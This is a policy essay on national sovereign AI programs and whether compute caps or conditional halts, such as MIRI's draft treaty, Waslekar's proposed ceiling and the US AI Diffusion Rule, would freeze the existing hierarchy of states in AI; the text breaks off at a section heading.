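# Sovereign AI programs as hedges against compute caps that would freeze the existing hierarchy

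## Background: national AI programs and the unequal distribution of computing power

A sovereign AI program is a state-backed effort to own or control AI models, computing facilities or data instead of depending on foreign suppliers. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) traces the present wave of programs to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and governments began to worry about how foreign chatbots would affect their economies, security and culture. Some governments responded with regulation. Many also paid for supercomputers, commissioned models in national languages, or made deals for American chips.

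Some proposals to limit advanced AI would take effect while these programs are still at an early stage. A compute cap limits how much computing power may go into training a model, or how many AI chips a state or firm may hold. A conditional halt stops more advanced AI development until stated conditions are met. Either could freeze the hierarchy by preserving the capability gap that existed when it took effect. The familiar precedent is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and, in Article VI, commits the parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Governments may be building national AI as a hedge against a similar division, spending now mainly to reduce their loss if access later closes. If they are, it matters how well the nuclear comparison holds and what a limit would have to offer the states that are behind.

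### Training, FLOP and chips

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, very large collections of numbers (called parameters or weights) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights start out close to random. To train a language model, software uses the model to predict each next word in a passage of text, measures how far each prediction was from the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then refine the model with further training before putting it to use.

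Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms and compute, which is short for computing power. The usual unit for compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total count of these operations over a whole training run. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, operations per second.)

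Engineers estimate the total computation used to train a standard language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. In 2023, Singapore's government launched SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. According to Chavez, the largest model in its first version had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 980 billion tokens. The formula gives about 4 × 10²² FLOP, a little under half of the 10²³ FLOP at which the research group Epoch AI starts to track a model as compute-intensive. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* equates 10²³ FLOP with a training cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced public model, had about 13 times as much training data as SEA-LION and more than 250 times as many parameters.

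Denmark's Gefion supercomputer has 1,528 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick for other AI chips. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, Gefion would reach 10²³ FLOP in two days. A run a thousand times larger, at 10²⁶ FLOP, would take all of Gefion a little over five years. That is too long to be practical, so the largest runs need many times more chips.

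This dependence on hardware is why proposals for limits often target chips. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can refuse to ship. Sastry and colleagues list three further properties that make compute a good target for policy. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Computing power is easy to measure and report. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines used in fabrication. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from chips made by one foundry in Taiwan.

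Controls on computing power work in practice, but imperfectly. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling through the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. The range is wide because chips, though easy to count when their owners declare them, are much harder to count when someone has a reason to hide them. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that better algorithms let a developer get more from a given amount of compute, so a fixed number of FLOP does not correspond to a fixed level of capability for long.

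### Who holds the computing power

The best recent figures come from customs records and estimates of domestic chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The American share is still rising. It was 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18% of the world total, but it relies more heavily on weaker chips, partly because of export controls.

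These figures describe where chips are located, but their ownership is even more unequal. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The big American firms also run data centers abroad, so they presumably own some of the 18% outside the two leading countries. A government may therefore have little say over what runs in a large data center on its soil.

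Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centers in operation or under construction in July 2026, of which three were in China (Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, 2026). Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Europe is in a weaker position than its wealth would suggest. All of its major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to contain less computing power than a single cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputing but have only marginal roles in AI, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

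World computing capacity is also growing quickly, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that it grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a national facility that a government never enlarges loses more than half of its share of the world total within twelve months.

### How far open-weight models trail

Compute measures inputs, and a state with few chips can still obtain a good model if someone gives one away. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, which also include the training data and code that others need to study or reproduce them. Closed models such as Claude and GPT stay on servers that their developers choose, and customers access them over the internet. A supplier can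 end that access but cannot recall open weights that a foreign ministry has already copied to its own machines.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka takes each open-weight model's score on an index that combines several tests and finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

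Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months on cybersecurity skills alone. All of these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true lag behind the frontier is therefore probably longer than three months, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

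Even so, a lag of several months is very short for countries that have spent nothing on training. It will stay that short only if companies in China and the United States keep publishing their weights and these countries own or rent enough chips to run the models, and the countries don't control either condition.

### Four kinds of sovereign AI program

Very few governments try to own everything from chips to models. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes sovereignty as a spectrum, with each country holding some layers of the technology and importing the rest. The figures below for Denmark, Taiwan and the Netherlands come from Chavez, and those for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) come from Joshi.

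| Kind of program | Example | Budget | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Denmark's Gefion, running since October 2024 | About $100 million, 15% of it from the state | Nvidia chips |
| Adapted open-weight model | Taiwan's TAIDE, launched in 2023 | $7.4 million | Meta's Llama models, Nvidia chips |
| Model trained from scratch | The Netherlands' GPT-NL, still unreleased in November 2024 | About $15 million | Nvidia chips |
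| Guaranteed foreign supply | The UAE's arrangements with the United States, since 2024 | No separate figure; $148 billion for all AI investment | Chips and frontier models |

Building data centers is the most direct answer to a shortage of compute, and the cost can be modest. France spent about $44 million on 1,456 H100s for its Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. In 2024 India planned to acquire 10,000 GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI), which Chavez estimated would cost $250 million to $300 million. By early 2026 its public facility had 38,000, all from American firms. Liang reports that the world's very large data centers hold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. If each of India's chips matched an H100, the facility would hold just under 0.1% of that total.

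Adapting an open-weight model is cheaper than training one from scratch, because the model already has general abilities and the government pays only for further training. Taiwan's developers trained Llama further on local government and media data, partly to offer an alternative to chatbots that must follow Chinese political rules. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then built the second set on Llama 3 and the third on Google's Gemma 2. The project's budget was about $52 million. An adapted model can be very good at Thai or Vietnamese while still getting most of its reasoning ability from a base model trained by a company in California.

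Training from scratch gives a state control over the data and design of its model, though national budgets pay for models far smaller than those at the frontier. Switzerland may have the most open national model. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla reports, released the weights, the data and the training code.

The UAE is an example of the last kind of program. In 2023 the Biden administration put the country on an export restrictions list because of its ties to Chinese technology firms. The UAE then reduced its reliance on Chinese technology, invested in American companies, hosted American supercomputers and aligned its security standards with Washington's. According to Joshi, this gave it reliable access to advanced AI but also made it more dependent on the United States. The $148 billion covers AI investments of every sort, at home and abroad, so it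 is not a measure of what the access itself cost. The arrangement rests on negotiation and on how much each side has to lose, so it is not quite assured access in the strict sense, which is a commitment by a supplier state not to cut off another state's use of AI models or chips.

Real programs mix these kinds. The UAE also pays for its own Falcon models. In February 2026 its state-owned technology group, G42, agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian rules on data. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that middle powers specialize in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other states, or hedge. Hedging there means using AI from several countries at once, a looser sense than spending on a capability in case access is cut off.

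Few states train their own models. Joshi finds that some governments prioritize data centers and chips and that fewer build or adapt models. Chavez's non-exhaustive list from November 2024 has seven governments with model projects. Six of them (Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden and the UAE) had trained at least one model from scratch or were doing so, though the Dutch and Spanish models had not yet been released. Switzerland has since joined them. France, Germany and Canada are borderline cases because they backed private developers such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. Even allowing for omissions, these states are a small fraction of the 193 members of the United Nations. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models with data to August 2026, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated compute used to train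 frontier models.

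## When a compute cap or a halt freezes the hierarchy, and when it does not

A limit on AI freezes the hierarchy only if it stops states that are behind from doing something the leaders have already done. Whether it does depends mostly on where negotiators set the threshold, what they count toward it, and what happens to existing models and chips.

### Four designs and whom they bind

A high ceiling is a uniform limit set above the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, a treaty might ban any run over 10²⁸. Every state accepts the same limit, but at first only the leader is close enough to be constrained by it. The others can keep scaling up their training runs until they reach it.

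A low ceiling is a uniform limit set below the largest training run so far, say at 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule is the same for everyone, but the leader already has a model trained above the limit. Unless the treaty requires owners to delete existing models, the leader keeps a model that nobody else may train.

A country quota limits chips instead of training runs, and it need not be uniform. Negotiators could allow every state the same number of chips, the same number per inhabitant, or a number proportional to its current stock. A supplier can also impose quotas on its customers without a treaty and exempt itself, which is roughly what the United States tried in January 2025.

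A conditional halt can also take the form of a temporary compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", enforced through operation limits built into the hardware, a global registry of chips, and controls on exports and production. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as the kind of figure that regulators might start from. While a halt is in force, it binds states just as a permanent ceiling at the same level would. But a halt can end, so a state that is behind has to care about who decides when the conditions hold.

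### How long catching up takes

Suppose the leader has trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and a follower has managed 10²⁵. Both increase their largest run fourfold every year, which is close to the pace that Epoch AI reported for frontier models in 2024. The time either one needs to reach a ceiling is:

years = log(ceiling ÷ largest run so far) ÷ log(4)

Under a ceiling of 10²⁸, the leader can grow by a factor of 10, which takes about 1.7 years, and the follower can grow by a factor of 1,000, which takes about 5 years. The leader therefore stops after 1.7 years, and the follower closes the hundredfold gap over the next 3.3 years. Without a ceiling, the follower would stay a hundredfold, or 3.3 years, behind.

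Fourfold annual growth is a generous assumption for the follower. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy almost 800,000 H100s for a year at the 40% efficiency used earlier for Denmark's Gefion. India's public facility, with 38,000 chips, would need about 21 years to complete it, even if every chip matched an H100. Even under a high ceiling, a follower that only doubles its largest run each year takes ten years to catch up instead of five, and one whose budget stays flat never does.

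If the ceiling is instead 10²⁴, both states are already above it, so neither may train at its current scale again. Each keeps its existing models, and the leader's best model was still trained with a hundred times as much compute as the follower's. A third state that had only reached 10²³ could grow for another 1.7 years before it had to stop. It would then be a thousandfold behind the leader and unable to match even the follower's best model.

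Quotas proportional to existing chip stocks have the same effect. Suppose the leader holds a million chips, the follower holds 10,000, and a treaty lets each add 20% a year. The ratio stays at 100 to 1, while the absolute gap grows from 990,000 chips to about 2.5 million in five years. An equal quota of 500,000 chips each would instead let the follower grow fiftyfold, but the leader would have to give up half its stock, which is a large concession.

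| Limit | Whom it stops | Leader's advantage in training compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 100-fold |
| Ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP | The leader after 1.7 years, the follower after 5 | None |
| Ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | Both at once | 100-fold, in the models they keep |
| Chip quotas proportional to present stocks | Both, at the same rate | 100-fold |
| Halt at present levels, still in force | Both at once | 100-fold |
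| Chip quota on the follower alone, at its present stock | The follower | About 100,000-fold |

The last row assumes that the leader keeps growing fourfold a year while the follower repeats runs of the same size. This case is extreme, but it shows why it matters so much whether the state that writes a quota is also bound by it.

### What algorithms and existing chips change

The example counts FLOP, but states want capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as researchers find better training methods. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

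Under a high ceiling this helps the follower, provided it learns the new methods. Its training runs grow fourfold a year and each operation does three times as much as it did the year before, so its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. After about 3.5 years, rather than 5, it would match the model the leader trained when it first reached the ceiling. But the leader can also retrain at the ceiling with newer methods. Once both are there, any remaining gap is due to know-how, which firms do keep to themselves. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave proprietary algorithms as one reason why the best closed models were stronger than the best open-weight ones.

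A low ceiling loosens over time as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce in a little over six years what takes 10²⁷ today. The ceiling would gradually do less to freeze the hierarchy, and it would also provide less of the safety it was meant to provide. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the threshold often. They suggest testing models on a broad set of abilities and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before.

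Lowering a ceiling in this way is harder on followers than it looks. If regulators cut the 10²⁸ FLOP ceiling by a factor of three every year, the leader meets it after about 11 months, with a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The follower meets it after 2.8 years, when the limit is only 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the follower has the leader's methods, that smaller run produces a model as good as the leader's, so it catches up sooner than it would under a fixed ceiling. If it doesn't have them, it is stuck with a worse model while the ceiling keeps dropping.

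A rule about training also leaves each state's existing chips untouched. A finished model needs chips to run, and a state with more of them can run more copies or let each copy work longer on a problem. On the shares given earlier, the United States could run four times as many copies of the same model as all countries outside the United States and China combined. An open-weight release closes the gap in models but not the gap in chips. Existing chips also determine who moves first when a halt ends or collapses. A state with a hundredth of the leader's chips would need 25 years to repeat a run that took the leader three months.

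### A low ceiling in detail: the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty combines a low compute cap with a conditional halt. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until development can proceed safely, possibly for decades. They concede that no government is ready to sign it, and they call their numbers best guesses.

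The draft does not restrict training runs below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state needs advance approval and must hand over all its training code and data for inspection. Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training, with exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP as a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they think the harm from setting the limit too high would be enormous. They also wanted a buffer against better algorithms. The limit was somewhat below the frontier even when they wrote. They put DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, since sixteen H100s need about a week to reach it.

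Sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, is also the most anyone could own without monitoring. Every party would have to move larger clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can visit within 120 days of the treaty's start. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few private individuals would spend, and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at good utilization. Scher and colleagues would have liked a lower limit, but small clusters are hard to find. They think inspectors could easily locate a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

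For a government with a national AI program, who gives the approvals matters more. An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. A training run in the middle band needs written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Singapore's first SEA-LION model, a chatbot for Southeast Asian languages, falls in that band at about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Under this draft, it would have needed permission from both Washington and Beijing and could have used only training techniques from an approved list.

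Scher and colleagues openly justify the council in terms of power. They say that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement can work without them, and that a small council can act quickly. They allow that other countries with leverage might join, and note that countries with large armies and economies will sign only if the deal suits them. Parties outside the council can recommend amendments, but the council is free to ignore them.

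They also explain why the limit has to cover states that pose no threat today. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next-closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. In their view, a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so exempting the states that are behind would only change which country builds it. A government can accept all of that and still object that the arrangement gives only the two leaders a veto.

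States that stay out would fare worse. By default, the draft bars parties from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that chips are acceptable only where they can be monitored, and that the right to own them gives governments a reason to join. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although the commentary raises the possibility of cutting that off too. A party that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes against a state building superintelligence, whether or not it ever signed.

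Two less prominent provisions would do as much as the training ceiling to preserve the current ranking of states. Parties may buy chips from each other fairly freely, but the whole council must agree to any sale of chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips at enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. That would prevent stockpiling, but if states mostly replace what they have, the present distribution of chips would change very slowly.

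### What happens to the models that already exist

The draft does not require anyone to delete a model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They regard a ban on using these models as unworkable because many have open weights. The draft instead limits any further training of an older model to less than 10²³ FLOP. Companies may keep running services such as ChatGPT on monitored chips, since the aim is to stop new capabilities while preserving the benefits of existing ones.

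The draft agreement would freeze the hierarchy because no article obliges the owner of a closed model to share it, though open-weight models would remain available to everyone. An American company with a model trained at 10²⁷ FLOP could go on selling access to it, or stop, and no other country could train a replacement. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for states agreeing to a limit below their existing maximum, but that treaty made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The AI draft would have the leaders give up future models while keeping the ones they already have.

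Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan, but the plan could also freeze the existing hierarchy. The United States would be unable to extend its lead, which is what matters to someone in Washington who expects to win the race, but it would keep the lead it had when the agreement was signed, which is what matters to someone in Jakarta or Brasília.

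The draft also closes off better algorithms as a way for a follower to catch up. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that without a ban, the clusters inspectors need to find would shrink threefold each year until ordinary home computers became dangerous. If they are right, a low cap cannot stay safe unless the treaty also blocks the main way a state with few chips might catch up. A treaty could soften this by sharing existing models more widely, but it could not drop the research ban and keep the rest.

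### A high ceiling in detail: Waslekar's inverse treaty

Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the international think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposed nearly the opposite in mid-2025. In Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, he urges India to rally developing countries behind a worldwide ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP for training and 10²¹ for inference (running a finished model). The ceiling would initially last ten years, with reviews every five. He also proposes a shared international laboratory to accompany it. He calls the plan an inverse NPT because it would restrain only a handful of very ambitious technology companies, mostly American and Chinese, and leave everyone else room to grow.

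Waslekar puts the ceiling at 100,000 times the compute India's models were then using, which implies Indian runs of about 10²³ FLOP. He expects capital, energy, hardware and talent to hold India back long before the ceiling does. He is surely right, but those limits also weaken the promise of catching up. If India's largest run grew fourfold each year, it would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.3 years, shortly before the ten years ran out and well after the first review. If it only doubled each year, it would take more than 16 years, and the leaders might be free to exceed the ceiling before India reached it.

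Waslekar does not specify whether the inference limit of 10²¹ operations is per second, per task or in total. A per-second limit would correspond to about a million H100s at full speed, so it would affect only giant companies. A total limit makes no sense, because Gefion would reach it in about 11 minutes. A working treaty would need to settle this, because a lead in chips would still give an advantage in inference under a ceiling on training.

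People who want limits for safety's sake have a bigger objection, which is that Waslekar's ceiling is too high. It is 10,000 times higher than MIRI's, and if algorithms improve threefold each year, a 10²⁸ run at the end of the ten years would match a run with about 60,000 times as much compute at the start. Anyone who fears superintelligence would regard that as barely a limit. The two proposals differ over fairness, but they differ primarily over how near the danger is. A ceiling can stop the leaders and still let others catch up if dangerous AI is far beyond what the leaders have already built, but there is no room to catch up safely if it is close to that level or below it.

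### Country quotas in practice: the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to running its own quota system. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden's presidency ended, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers.

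Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, formed the top tier. Companies there could generally keep buying chips without a license if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes formed the bottom tier and remained under a near-total ban. All other countries, including India, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE, were in the middle tier.

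A country in the middle tier could import chips totaling 790 million units of "total processing performance" from 2025 through 2027. One H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the quota came to about 50,000 H100s. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on export controls* gives the same figure. A government that made security commitments to Washington could get up to twice that quota. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer needed no license.

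Fifty thousand H100s running together for three months could train a model at about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far beyond any national model discussed so far. But the quota covered a whole country, including its companies and universities, and a facility as large as India's would take up about three quarters of it. The quota was also fixed, so at the 2.6-fold yearly growth given earlier, a country that filled it at once would see its share of world capacity fall by 85% within two years. The United States set no quota for itself, so the country quota resembled a milder version of the last row of the table above.

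The rule had a second route for large data centers. A company from the middle tier that passed a strict security review could build up its own allocation in each country, rising from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 by early 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these chips did not count against the national quota, and that several approved companies could operate in the same country. This eightfold rise is about 2.8-fold a year, a little faster than world capacity has grown, so companies on this route would have roughly kept their place relative to the leaders.

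Officials deliberately set the company allocations so that the permitted clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need. They said openly that buyers in the middle tier should be able to develop models "short of the frontier". No other government policy described in this section comes as close to writing the hierarchy into law.

American cloud companies also faced limits on where they could put their AI computing power. An approved company from the top tier of countries could put no more than a quarter of its computing power outside that tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

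Separately from its controls on chips, the rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with a presumption of refusal for buyers outside the top tier. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best open one, because a thief would gain nothing from stealing it. The rule placed no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so a middle-tier country could still use the best systems as a customer. It did restrict that country's ability to hold the weights or build an equally capable model.

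The official reasons for the rule were the risk that chips or weights would leak to China and other adversaries, and the legal duty to maintain American technological leadership. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published with the rule, stated the aim more bluntly: that "the world’s AI runs on American rails". A government in the middle tier could read that as an offer of reliable supply or as a statement of who would control the supply.

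The quotas never took full effect. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a law firm's notice to clients, reports that officials had orders not to enforce the rule and that the department planned to issue a replacement. In the four months the episode lasted, governments learned that one supplier could assign most of the world to a tier without a treaty or a vote, and that the next administration could reverse that decision just as quickly.

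### National models against the thresholds

The formula used earlier for SEA-LION, six times parameters times tokens, shows which national programs each limit would affect. The larger version of Apertus, Switzerland's open model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Under the MIRI draft | Distance below Waslekar's ceiling |
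|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION, first version (Singapore) | 4 × 10²² FLOP | Needs American and Chinese approval | 250,000-fold |
| Indian models in mid-2025, as Waslekar's comparison implies | 10²³ FLOP | Need American and Chinese approval | 100,000-fold |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters (Switzerland) | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Too large to train | 1,600-fold |

All three are below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for the Diffusion Rule's controls on weights, and Apertus would have been exempt anyway because its weights are public.

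Apertus is about six times over the MIRI ceiling, although it is nowhere near the frontier. Switzerland could keep using it, since the draft treaty leaves existing models alone, but could not train a successor on the same scale. A new model of that size could be trained on only about 2.4 trillion tokens, less than a sixth as many as Apertus. For the Netherlands, whose GPT-NL was still unreleased in November 2024, the treaty's start date might matter more to the program than anything its engineers did. The ceiling is aimed at superintelligence, but at this level it would also end the more ambitious national projects.

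Programs that need less compute would be less restricted. Under the draft treaty, Taiwan's adaptation of Llama would count as further training of an existing model, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens, a substantial amount of material in a national language. The government would still depend on whichever base models companies had published before the treaty took effect.

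## The argument that states build models to avoid have-not status

The MIRI draft treaty would let Switzerland keep Apertus but not replace it. A government that expects a treaty like this has a reason to finish its own model before the limit starts. Otherwise it risks becoming a have-not, meaning a state without the restricted capability at that point.

### What counts as a hedge

The term "hedging" in this sense comes from the study of nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of countries to build the bomb, and Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, set out to explain why so few did. Some governments abandoned their programs, some held back, and others hedged. A hedging state stops short of a weapon but keeps, or appears to keep, the technical ability to make one within a few weeks to a few years. Levite attributes this restraint mostly to the political climate the United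 States created, and he warns that some of these states could reverse their decisions.

To hedge against an AI cap, a state would need a finished model, or chips that the treaty lets it keep, by the cut-off date, because the treaty would classify states by what they had on that date. A nuclear hedger stops short of building a weapon and counts on being able to build one later. A cap on training or chips would forbid that later step, so skilled staff and a half-built data center would lose much of their value on the day the cap took effect.

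Governments also build models for reasons unrelated to a cap, and the resulting programs can look identical from outside.

| Aim | What the state wants | What could satisfy it without a national model |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge against a cap | To be in the better class when the limit starts | A limit that lets latecomers catch up |
| Industrial policy | Companies, jobs and tax revenue at home | Another industry with better returns |
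| Culture and language | AI that handles its languages and customs well | A foreign model with good local training |
| Insurance against a supplier | Service that a foreign government cannot switch off | Open weights on its own chips, or a second supplier |
| Influence in negotiations | A say in the rules | Control of something else that the leaders need |

India has other reasons to build AI models, and would want good ones in Hindi and Tamil even if nobody had proposed a compute cap. The IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.14 billion, pays for computing facilities and for multilingual tools such as Sarvam's language model and the translation platform Bhashini. *Sovereign AI* (2025) connects such programs with cultural identity and strategic autonomy.

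Influence doesn't always require a model either. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India gain influence in AI governance by delaying commitments, aligning selectively with larger powers and mediating between rival sets of rules. A national model might make these diplomatic methods more effective, but a state can use them without one.

Insurance against losing a supplier is the hardest aim to distinguish from a hedge against a compute cap. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The shutdown was temporary, and newer Claude Fable models are on public sale. A government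 that lost access that month could still turn to another supplier, download an open-weight model or start training its own. A cap would bind the government and all its suppliers at once. Insurance is also useful whenever it is ready, whereas a hedge against a cap has to be ready before the cap begins. A program that speeds up when talks about a cap advance is therefore better evidence of hedging than a large budget.

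### Would a cap come, and would it sort states by what they hold?

The argument depends on four premises: a cap is likely enough to matter, it would sort states by what they hold when it starts, a national program can move a state into the better class, and no cheaper option would protect the state as well.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a cap, but the idea is no longer fringe in Washington. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centers. *Press Play To Continue*, by Anton Leicht, treats the bill as one version of a pause on AI. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, opposes a pause and has written extensively about what middle powers should do. A limit wouldn't need every country's consent. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access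 could restrain countries that stay outside an agreement, and the United States issued the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 on its own.

American politics is the best reason to think a cap is unlikely. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate its AI policy, because AI is too strategically important and refusing foreign interference is an easy way to win support at home. This is persuasive about a treaty that other countries press on the United States, but much less so about a limit that Washington adopts for its own reasons and then extends to others through its control of chips.

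Such a limit might also divide states according to what they already hold. It would need the consent of the leading powers, which are unlikely to sign away what they have. Even Scher and colleagues do not ask them to give up existing models.

But a limit can sort states by criteria other than whether they have a national model. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to the first of those essays, quotes a summary from Sanders's office saying that the moratorium bill would ban US exports of advanced chips to any country without comparable laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. A government could qualify for those exports by passing such laws, and a national model would not help it. Leverage might also win a country a seat on the MIRI draft's council, but the Netherlands gets far more leverage from ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, than it could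 from GPT-NL.

### Could a national program change a state's class?

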